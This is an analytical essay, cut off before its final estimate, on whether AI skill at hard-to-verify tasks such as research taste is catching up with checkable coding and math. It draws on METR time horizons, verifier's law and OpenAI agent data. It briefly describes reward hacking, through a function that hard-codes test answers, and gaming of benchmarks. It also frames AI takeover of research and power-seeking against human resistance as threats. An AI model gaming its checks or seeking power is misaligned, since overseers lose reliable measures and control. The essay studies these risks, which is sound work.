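# Signs that AI progress on hard-to-verify skills is catching up with verifiable domains

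## What makes a task hard to verify, and why might that slow AI?

Artificial intelligence has improved fastest at work that a machine can check. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now prove theorems and build large programs, but their progress in strategy, writing and choosing research questions has been slower, or at least harder to see. Researchers call a task verifiable if someone can check its result quickly, cheaply and reliably, usually with a program. A hard-to-verify task, or fuzzy task, has a result that is slow or expensive to judge, or open to dispute, such as a business plan or a proposal for an experiment. The distinction matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, because several of the harms that worry people most seem to require fuzzy skills and may come later if those skills do.

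### Training with an automatic check

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Much of the recent gain in mathematics and code comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model tries a problem many times and an automatic check rewards the correct attempts.

Take a problem small enough to follow by hand: write a function that receives a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. A programmer supplies three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, the list 5, 5, 4 should give 4, and a list holding only 7 should give "none". Training then runs like this:

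1. The model reads the problem and writes, say, sixteen attempts. It picks each fragment of text with some randomness, so the attempts differ. Some sort the list and return the second entry, while others remove duplicates first.
2. A program runs every attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and compares the outputs with the tests. The attempts that only sort the list return 5 for the list 5, 5, 4, and fail.
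3. Suppose four attempts pass all three tests. Each of those earns a reward of 1, and the other twelve earn 0.
4. In one common version of the method, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, here 4/16 or 0.25. A passing attempt ends up with +0.75 and a failing one with −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the text of the passing attempts becomes a little more probable and the text of the failing ones a little less.
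5. The process moves on to the next problem, and repeats over a very large number of them.

This training doesn't require anyone to supply a correct solution. But if all sixteen attempts fail, or all sixteen pass, every score equals the average, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The useful problems are therefore the ones the model solves only some of the time. The check is also only as good as its tests. A function that just looked up the three expected answers would earn full reward but be useless on any other input.

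Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, lists three requirements for the training environment: it must be resettable, so the model can start afresh; efficient, so the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. The little function meets all three in a fraction of a second. A marketing campaign does badly on all three, because the company can't take back a launch, each attempt takes months, and the sales figures mix the campaign's effect with everything else that happened that quarter. For such tasks, Karpathy writes, ability has to come from imitating examples or from generalization, in which skills learned on some tasks carry over to others. Developers also use rubric rewards, in which a second model scores an answer against a list of criteria. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, code and mathematics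 show larger and more measurable gains than writing or consulting, where developers have no clean metric to optimize.

### How researchers measure progress on checkable work

Tasks with automatic checks also make progress easy to track. The best-known measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates as new models appear, defines it as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. An agent is a model with tools and a surrounding program that lets it act over many steps. The usual figure is the 50% horizon.

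METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers assembled 170 tasks, had skilled people and AI agents attempt them, and recorded how long the successful people took and how often each agent succeeded. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns task length into a probability of success. It can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

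Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon was roughly one fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about one hour.

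A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own. An agent with a five-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. People misread the measure often enough that one of the method's main developers published a list of corrections (METR, 2026).

The 2025 paper found that AI performed much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that all existing evaluations include too few fuzzy tasks, which are more common in the long software jobs people actually do. If so, the time horizon mostly measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, and a rising curve doesn't show whether AI is also improving on those that are hard to check.

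### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a problem and checking a solution can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind Instagram, yet any layperson can tell whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it. Some solutions are even harder to check than to propose. Anybody can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli in five seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

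From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
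4. The check has little noise, so its verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check gives a continuous reward, so that solutions can be ranked from worse to better.

The second-largest-number function has the first three properties. The attempt with the stored answers shows a weakness in the fourth, which more tests would mostly fix. The task lacks the fifth because code either passes or fails, but Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples still produces a graded score. His example of a problem with all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. It comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves candidate solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. Every valid packing has a size, and smaller is better. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem of this type within a few years.

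Work done in advance can also make a task easier to verify. A competition math problem is trivial to grade once it has an answer key, and a coding problem is easy to grade once someone has written tests with good coverage. Much of the effort in AI training goes into this kind of preparation.

The name "law" overstates the evidence. No one has measured the proportion, and Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that people proposed. Wei himself notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there is little evidence about the tasks where the law predicts slow progress. The mechanism behind the law is easier to defend. A network learns more when it can take many training steps and each step provides a clear signal.

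### The different ways a task can be hard to check

Tasks can fall short of Wei's properties in different ways, and a developer would need a different remedy for each. Sorting all tasks into "easy" and "hard" to verify hides these differences.

Sometimes a good check exists but is too expensive. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) gives the example of optimizing a full-scale AI training run. Engineers need expensive experiments to find out whether a change keeps the run correct and makes it more efficient, so a model can't run thousands of them for practice.

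Slow feedback can also make a task hard to verify. The bison diet has this problem, and so does a strategy memo whose predictions come true or fail over the following six months. Feedback on research ideas may be the slowest of all. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that even peer review often fails to show how much a research idea will matter, and that only time and the idea's effect in the world can settle the question.

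Other tasks are hard to verify because people disagree about the standard or never set one. Two literary critics may want different things from the same novel. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a good document on company culture. It suggests that a firm might judge the document by a later effect it can measure, such as profit. That replaces a disputed standard with a slow and noisy one, which may or may not be an improvement.

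In other cases, people mostly agree on the standard, but only experts can apply it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, with the correct answer being the one experienced researchers preferred. To make the labels consistent enough to use, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only judgments they held with strong confidence. Even then, *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels on 77% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A training signal made from such judgments would be scarce and noisy even if experts were willing to provide them.

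The UK note adds tasks that are unsafe to verify, a category missing from Wei's list. The most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Petri dish experiments are safe but may not predict what happens in a person. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, may face the most extreme version of this problem, because nobody could go back and correct the method after a misaligned superintelligence caused a catastrophe.

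Finally, a task can look impossible to verify because current models are bad at it. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, twelve models released over three years each had three tries at reproducing a published AI safety experiment in which two players argue over the identity of a handwritten digit. A list of 14 requirements defined a correct reproduction. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as simply right or wrong, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. With the earliest models, a grader would have had almost nothing to separate good attempts from bad, as in the coding example where all sixteen attempts failed. This suggests that a task that seems unverifiable now may become verifiable as models improve. But it is only one task, and a heavily code-based one, so it is weak evidence about whether research judgment has also been improving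 unnoticed.

Of these kinds of difficulty, expensive checks should be overcome first, because the signal is sound and money or cheaper computing can buy more of it. Tasks with a slow but definite outcome probably come next. Developers can't shorten a six-month wait, but they can train on old questions whose answers are now known, or collect results from users weeks after the advice they received. The order after that is less clear. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, makes a distinction that cuts across these categories, between properties for which human judgment is the final authority and properties that depend on facts in the world. He considers the first cheap to verify, presumably because a language model can stand in for the human reader, and the second expensive. If so, it should become possible to check whether an essay is clear or moving sooner than whether a claim about next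 year's economy is correct, though both seem fuzzy today. A shortage of experts and real disagreement among them will be harder to solve with money, and more money won't help at all where checks are unsafe.

### Why an easy check helps twice

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published his post in April 2026 after finding that he had underestimated models on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas. He revised his forecasts as a result. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, but he now estimated that it was around twenty times longer and thought a factor well above a hundred was plausible. That put the horizon somewhere between a month and several years of human work.

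His explanation is that an easy check helps both during training and afterward, when the model is working. In training, a developer can use the check to reward correct attempts and to compare versions of a model. While working, the model can write and run its own tests, fix what fails, and repeat until the budget runs out, so a bad decision does little harm if a test soon exposes it.

A toy calculation shows how much catching mistakes could matter. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps. Its chance of completing n steps without one is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 50% after about 69 steps. If tests let it catch and repair 95% of those mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls to 0.05%, and the model can take almost 1,400 steps before reaching the same threshold. That is twenty times as many steps, even though its individual decisions are no better. Real failures are less random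 than this. Greenblatt notes that a 50% success rate mostly reflects some tasks being harder for the model than others, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism without measuring the size of its effect.

Greenblatt's own trials fit this account, though he keeps the exact tasks private. On two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low and the models set some priorities poorly, but continued iteration kept those choices from ruining the result. He also gave them a hard AI research problem where results were easy to check but earlier work had already used up the easy gains. The models made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their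 time on small tweaks. Easy checking therefore helps less when the work depends on ideas, and Greenblatt treats the need for ideas as a second dimension, separate from verification.

The two points of help give him an ordering of tasks in three levels:

1. Tasks that are easy and cheap to check, for the developer in training and for the model as it works.
2. Tasks that a developer can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the model can't easily check for itself. A mathematics question with a hidden answer key would be a case.
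3. Tasks that are harder to check for everyone.

Greenblatt thinks performance differs much more between the first and second levels than between the second and third. This is his impression from working with the models, and he offers no measurements. If he is right, much of the models' large lead on long software projects comes from their ability to correct themselves as they run, and comparing those projects with fuzzy work overstates how far their underlying skill at fuzzy work lags.

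He still thinks models fall short on skill. He writes that in many domains they have "quite bad" taste and judgment, meaning the ability to make sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He says both are improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to act as agents. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mainly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and transfers poorly between domains. If so, where developers have done little reinforcement learning, taste would improve only as fast as pretraining, which he estimates is two to three times slower than overall AI progress.

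### The argument that the gap buys time

The safety argument built on all this has a simple form:

1. Some of the gravest dangers from AI require good judgment as well as technical skill.
2. Judgment is hard to verify, and skills that are hard to verify are hard to train.
3. So AI will acquire the necessary judgment later than it acquires skill in mathematics and code.
4. **Therefore** those dangers will arrive later than progress in mathematics and code would suggest, and people have the interval in which to prepare.

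Under the first premise, people most often worry that AI will take over AI research, with each generation of systems building the next faster than anyone can supervise. Doing that without people seems to require research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and of interpreting the results. An AI that tried to gain power against human resistance would also need strategies that work against opponents who adapt.

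The second premise rests on the mechanism that Wei and Karpathy describe. As *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports the argument, feedback on research taste takes so long that substitutes such as AI judges, human preferences or simulated research worlds won't be enough, so a competent AI research assistant is further off than the coding results imply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has expressed a milder doubt. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes him as 90% sure that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. His remaining uncertainty is mostly about tasks that aren't verifiable, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

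Buffer time is the time left before AI reaches a dangerous level on the hard-to-verify skills that a given danger requires. It varies because different dangers require different skills. Breaking into a computer system is easy to check because the attack either works or it doesn't, and Greenblatt found models quite good at autonomous hacking with a moderate amount of supporting software. The gap in judgment therefore provides little or no buffer time for hacking, though it might provide years for fully automated AI research.

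Another premise, usually unstated, is that safety researchers can make good use of the interval. The UK note gives a reason to examine this premise, which is that alignment methods can be harder to test than other AI research. In ordinary AI research, the answer to a fuzzy question, such as whether an idea is any good, eventually shows up in benchmark scores. But there may be no safe way to test an alignment method that merely looks good to its human evaluators. If safety researchers hope to hand much of their own work to AI during the interval, they will be relying on the same hard-to-verify skills that AI is late to develop.

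## What would show that the gap is closing?

For AI to be catching up on hard-to-verify tasks, it must be improving faster at them than at verifiable ones. Improving at the same rate isn't enough. People often treat any improvement on hard-to-verify tasks as evidence of catching up, but a new model that writes better business plans than its predecessor may have improved even more at code.

### How to measure the lag

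The lag is how long ago models were as good at verifiable tasks as they are now at hard-to-verify ones. If today's best model succeeds at four-hour strategy tasks half the time, and the best model eleven months ago succeeded at four-hour coding tasks half the time, the lag is eleven months.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every d_v months on verifiable tasks and every d_f months on hard-to-verify ones. In one month, fuzzy ability rises by 1/d_f of a doubling. Verifiable ability needed d_v months for each doubling, so it once covered the same ground in d_v/d_f months. The calendar has moved on by one month, and the matching point in the history of verifiable skill has moved on by d_v/d_f months. The difference is the change in the lag:

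change in lag per month = 1 − d_v/d_f

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. If hard-to-verify skills had a doubling time of 5 months, their lag behind software would grow by 0.28 months each month (1 − 3.6/5), whereas a doubling time of 3 months would shrink it by 0.2 months each month.

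To see this in hours, take invented starting points of 32 hours for the verifiable horizon and 4 hours for the fuzzy one. The fuzzy horizon is three doublings behind, so the lag is 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months. A year later the figures would be these:

| Fuzzy doubling time | Verifiable horizon | Fuzzy horizon | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 323 hours | 21 hours | 15 | 14.2 months |
| 3.6 months | 323 hours | 40 hours | 8 | 10.8 months |
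| 3 months | 323 hours | 64 hours | 5 | 8.4 months |

Fuzzy skill grows at least fivefold in every row, including the one where it falls further behind. The distance in hours also widens in every row, from 28 hours at the start to more than 250, so a chart in plain hours would seem to show a growing gap even while models were catching up. Catching up can also be slow, since a lag of 10.8 months that shrinks by 0.2 months each month takes four and a half years to disappear.

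Buffer time depends on d_f and on how good a model has to be before it is dangerous, so it can be short even while the lag grows. At a doubling time of 5 months, the fuzzy horizon in this example would take about 27 months to go from 4 hours to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work.

The formula assumes steady rates, but the rates have changed. The correct d_v is therefore the doubling time verifiable skill had when it was at fuzzy skill's current level. METR put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, much slower than the recent pace. If fuzzy skill now doubles every 5 months, and verifiable skill took 6.5 months per doubling at the same level, the lag shrinks by 0.3 months per month. Yet verifiable skill now doubles every 3.6 months, so the ratio between the two horizons is still growing. Because a general speed-up in AI can look like catching up, reports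 of a shrinking lag should also include the ratio.

### Whether the measurements can bear the comparison

The choice of test can produce a gap nearly as large as the one between doubling times of 3.6 and 5 months. METR (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131 when it moved to a new set of tasks. If the shorter figure had described code and the longer one strategy, the formula would have shown a lag growing by 0.2 months each month. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 5.8, for a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A program scores those problems too, so checkability can't explain why the figure is higher than 3.6. The two estimates cover different periods as well as different tasks.

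The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affected only the fuzzy tasks and not the verifiable ones, it would shift the measured lag between them by more than four months at the current pace.

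A deeper objection is that no measure of AI ability has reliably equal intervals. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small step in score may correspond to a large step in ability or the reverse. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear case in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. When he dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, he found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A hard-to-verify skill now crossing that easier range would seem to be improving unusually fast.

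The lag is less vulnerable to this objection than the doubling times are, because it depends only on the dates when the two skills reached the same level. Stretching the scale doesn't change those dates. The fuzzy skill may be improving quickly because it is on an easy part of the scale, but the verifiable skill also went through that part quickly.

Measuring the lag requires a fair way to match levels across different kinds of work, and human time may not provide one. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software but 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed.

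Saturated tests cause a simpler error. When models near full marks on a mathematics benchmark, their scores have to level off whether or not their ability does. Scores on a fuzzy benchmark with room at the top keep rising, so the two lines converge on the chart. Lewis adds that the mix of tests changes along with the models. Many new benchmarks in 2024 focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest, and he suspects that this accounts for some of the acceleration people saw that year. His explanation is plausible, though he concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive.

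### Steady progress behind a pass mark

Real improvement can also go undetected for years. The clearest example is the debate experiment about handwritten digits that twelve models tried to reproduce. In the original study, a small neural network acts as the judge and learns to recognise a digit from only six pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both use a search algorithm to choose their moves. The 14 requirements for a correct reproduction cover both the judge and the game.

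GPT-3 lost track of the task almost immediately. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but made conceptual mistakes, such as failing to train it on sparse pixels or letting the players move at random. GPT-4 Turbo used placeholder functions for the hard parts. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real search and debate procedure, in one of three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts succeeded from GPT-5 onward, including all three by GPT-5.6.

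A pass-or-fail grade hid the gains before GPT-5 because the pass rate stays close to zero through most of the improvement. If a model meets each of 14 requirements with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability p¹⁴. That is about 1 in 16,000 at p = 0.5, 23% at 0.9, and 75% at 0.98.

The experiment covers one task and 36 attempts, and the researcher wrote the requirements personally. Counting requirements can also overstate progress. An attempt ruined by the missing minus sign could still meet most of them, so a partial score can rise for a long time before the work is useful.

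Two people on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the same issue shortly before OpenAI released o3. One thought that models had made roughly no progress at innovation and reliability between GPT-3 and o1. The other replied that if GPT-2 had been four standard deviations worse than an average person at these things, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one, an observer waiting for real innovations would have seen none from any of them. That is a fair reply to someone who infers a lack of progress from a lack of finished results, but it isn't evidence of progress. The observer would also have seen no innovations if the models hadn't improved at all, so a graded measure is needed to distinguish the two cases.

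### Graders, leaks and the choice of tasks

A person or another model has to judge the results of a hard-to-verify task, and that grader may be too lenient. If it is equally lenient with every model, the scores will be too high but the trend will still be roughly right. The trend becomes unreliable if the grader is more lenient with newer models, for instance because they write more polished prose and the grader mistakes polish for substance.

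Lenient grading affects verifiable tasks as well. METR (2026) found that project maintainers wouldn't accept many of the code changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Inflated scores for code make the lag look longer than it is. The fairest comparison would use holistic grading for both kinds of task, with people judging whether the work as a whole is usable.

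A developer can train toward a test even without seeing its questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the tasks behind much of METR's chart are publicly documented, and that only about six of them were in the two-to-four-hour range, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained on such contests could raise its model's measured horizon without making the model better at long tasks in general. Benchmarks for hard-to-verify skills may be even easier to game, since expert grading is expensive and the test sets are often small.

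Scores can also mislead when a task stops being hard to verify. METR notes that anything a machine can grade can become a training environment. Measuring progress on a fuzzy skill requires a way to score it, and if the method works, developers can train on it. The 14 requirements, for example, would make a good reward. Once developers train against such a list, higher scores show that one more task has become verifiable, and they may show nothing about judgment elsewhere. The effect on buffer time depends on which task it is. If a particular danger requires that skill, the danger is closer, however the model learned the skill. But if the task is a stand-in, chosen because it was easy to write criteria for, the score can rise without any improvement in the dangerous skill.

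Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that the gap between these benchmarks and real work inside AI companies is widening. Records of real use, such as the internal data on coding agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), avoid artificial tasks. But people choose which tasks to give a model, and they mostly choose ones they expect it to succeed at.

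People's choice of which tasks to give a model can distort the trend in its success rate in either direction. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the tasks people give it are easy, it succeeds 78% of the time. Its successor succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so people try more hard tasks, until half are hard. The success rate drops to about 68%, although the new model is better at both kinds. Now suppose the first model's users start with an even mix, learn where it fails, and stop giving it most of the hard tasks, until 90% are easy. Its success rate rises from 60% to 84%, although the model hasn't changed.

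An experimenter can keep users from steering models toward easy work by choosing the task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But running time is very easy to check, so this pilot provides a design for studying hard-to-verify work but no evidence about it.

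### Easy to check, or easy to split up?

All of this assumes that AI is better at some tasks than others because their results are easier to check. Another explanation, from a commenter on Greenblatt's post about very large software tasks, is that those tasks are also easy to divide, and that a huge team of people who each knew little about the whole project could finish them through many small improvements.

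To capture this, the commenter proposed replacing the time one person would need for a task with the shortest time T such that an unlimited supply of people, each working on the project for only T hours, could finish it. For rewriting an existing program, a few days per person might be enough, even if the program took years to write. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up what the original program does in that case, fix the fault and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Searching for security flaws also divides well, because different people can look in different places. The commenter thought that the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks, measured this way, might be a few days or a week, whereas Greenblatt had estimated between a month and several years.

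Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely under the commenter's new definition. But he objected that his models hadn't relied on endless effort, since their budget was between 1% and 100% of what human labour would cost. He also thought a one-week horizon under that definition could greatly speed up AI research, because models may turn out to be unusually good at leaving notes for one another and picking up a project partway through.

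The two explanations are hard to separate because tests both show whether work is correct and let a worker fix one piece without understanding the rest. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need tasks that are easy to check or easy to divide, but not both. An algorithm whose parts all depend on one another may be easy to test but hard to build piece by piece, and Greenblatt lists algorithm-heavy software among the things that are harder to build iteratively. Summarising several hundred interviews is easy to divide, but people may disagree about what makes a good summary. Models should do better on the algorithm if checkability matters more, and better on the interviews if ease of division matters more.

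A long piece of work is weaker evidence of progress if it can be split into short, separate tasks. Suppose a team of AI agents produces a long market report that experts admire. If the report consists of two hundred short company profiles, the agents have shown that they can do a fuzzy task of perhaps an hour, two hundred times. Deciding which market to enter would be a better test, because it requires considering the whole problem at once. One commenter expected models to perform worse on that sort of work, and to improve less with further reinforcement learning, than their record on software would suggest.

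### What earlier lists watched for

Other writers have listed signs to watch, usually to judge how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do, will arrive. A list posted on LessWrong in early 2025 set out observations that would help distinguish a slow scenario from a fast one. In the slow scenario, gains stay confined to self-contained tasks with clear right or wrong answers. The fast scenario requires developers to extend the training methods that worked for mathematics and code to tasks without clear answers. The indicators included agents that can plan over several hours, models that can draft a marketing campaign from a company's scattered internal documents, resistance to scams and trickery, adoption beyond enthusiasts, rising investment in data centres, and about one major technical breakthrough a year. In the fast scenario, the author expected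 major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

Several of these bear directly on fuzzy skills, and the marketing campaign is a particularly good choice. Investment in data centres is much less useful, since AI's success at coding alone could cause a boom in spending. Adoption depends on regulation and habit as well as ability, as the author acknowledged. The larger problem is that most items on the list are about whether something improves or appears, so all of them could come true while verifiable skills improved even faster.

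*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* took agents' failures at mundane tasks, such as booking a return flight with a choice of seats, as a reason to expect a longer wait for AGI. Booking a flight is tedious to automate but easy to verify, because the traveller can check whether the ticket is right. Those failures may have had more to do with the poor perception that METR found in visual computer use. If agents have since improved at booking flights, that would matter for office work but would be weak evidence that judgment is catching up. The same post suggests watching how long the largest training runs take, but this measures the effort put into AI rather than the kind of skill it produces.

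### A test for any proposed sign

Five questions catch most of these errors:

1. Does success depend on judgment about the whole task, or could many people with little context finish it in pieces?
2. Would experts call the result usable, and did they hold every model to the same standard?
3. Could developers have trained on the task, on close copies of it, or on its scoring criteria?
4. Did researchers fix the tasks in advance, or did users choose what to delegate?
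5. Are there graded scores for several generations of models, alongside scores on verifiable tasks from the same period and on a comparable scale?

Without the comparison in the last question, even excellent evidence shows only that models are improving. The debate experiment has this limitation because it included no verifiable task for comparison.

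## Are agents catching up on messy real-world work?

In August 2025 METR published a small study comparing automatic tests of an agent's code with a person's judgment of whether the work is usable. The researchers took 18 issues, which are requests for a fix or a new feature, from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from earlier that year, attempted the issues without seeing the maintainers' tests.

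One issue was a request for a function that extracts part of a string and treats every emoji as a single character. A test can check that the function returns the pizza from the middle of a string of flower, pizza and hand emojis, but not whether the documentation makes sense or the next developer will be able to maintain the code.

The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a 95% margin of 19 points either way. The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four usable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole issue.

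Problems with documentation, formatting and code quality were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. There were few attempts, but this weakly suggests that writing code that works and writing code a project can use are partly separate skills. METR thought agents' ability to write usable code might be improving at a similar pace to their ability to write working code, but from a lower starting point.

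The study couldn't test that idea because it covered only one model. It also used a basic agent on two projects with unusually strict standards, and zero successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%. The study is good evidence of a gap in 2025, but finding out whether the gap has since narrowed requires a series of measurements.

### Benchmark tasks and delegated tasks in 2026

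For checkable tasks, that series is METR's time horizon. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, as mentioned. METR needed harder tasks to measure this because its previous set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that people had been timed on only five of them. The update also includes open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work needs judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

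Two days earlier, OpenAI had released figures on the tasks its own researchers delegate to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains on real work in a company's own code and computing systems.

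The success rates are estimates. For its September report on the same subject, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcome of each task. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The November figures come from an updated version of this method, so they aren't exactly comparable to the September figures.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the work that is hardest to verify. The September report also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced. OpenAI's series therefore covers messy work, with unfamiliar systems and loosely worded requests, but mostly work where someone could eventually tell whether the agent had succeeded, so it provides much less evidence about judgment.

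Counting only unassisted successes also makes the agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so including assisted successes more than doubles the agents' success rate. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, even though unassisted agents still failed at most half-day tasks.

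Coding agents' success varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated rates from August to mid-October of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The headline of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes writing serving code as core software engineering, which is too broad a term for one specialised kind of code. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference well, because engineers can run serving code and time it, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some interpretation. The difficulty of the systems involved may matter more.

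### How much of the rise is a change in the tasks?

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) repeats the warning. Sorting tasks by length corrects for a shift from long tasks to short ones, but a shift toward easier kinds of work can still raise the completion rate within each length band.

The September report gives some evidence of such a shift. It lists monitoring training runs, the work with the 79% success rate, among the uses that grew notably between January and August. If monitoring's share of a band rose from 5% to 20% while agents succeeded at a constant 25% of everything else, the overall rate would rise from about 28% to 36% without any improvement in the agents. That 8-point gain is roughly a third of the 23 points OpenAI observed for two-to-four-hour tasks. Monitoring would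 have had to grow from nothing to about two fifths of the work to produce nearly the whole rise.

These shares are invented, and the real tasks in each band may also have become harder, because OpenAI's researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. Usage was changing fast enough for either effect to be large. The median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though more expensive models may explain part of the increase.

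The mix probably doesn't explain the whole increase, given how much the rate rose in both bands. But the size of the real improvement is uncertain without a fixed set of tasks to repeat.

### A rough estimate of the lag

The estimate below converts OpenAI's figures into a time horizon that can be compared with METR's. Neither organisation has published this estimate, and it depends on several assumptions.

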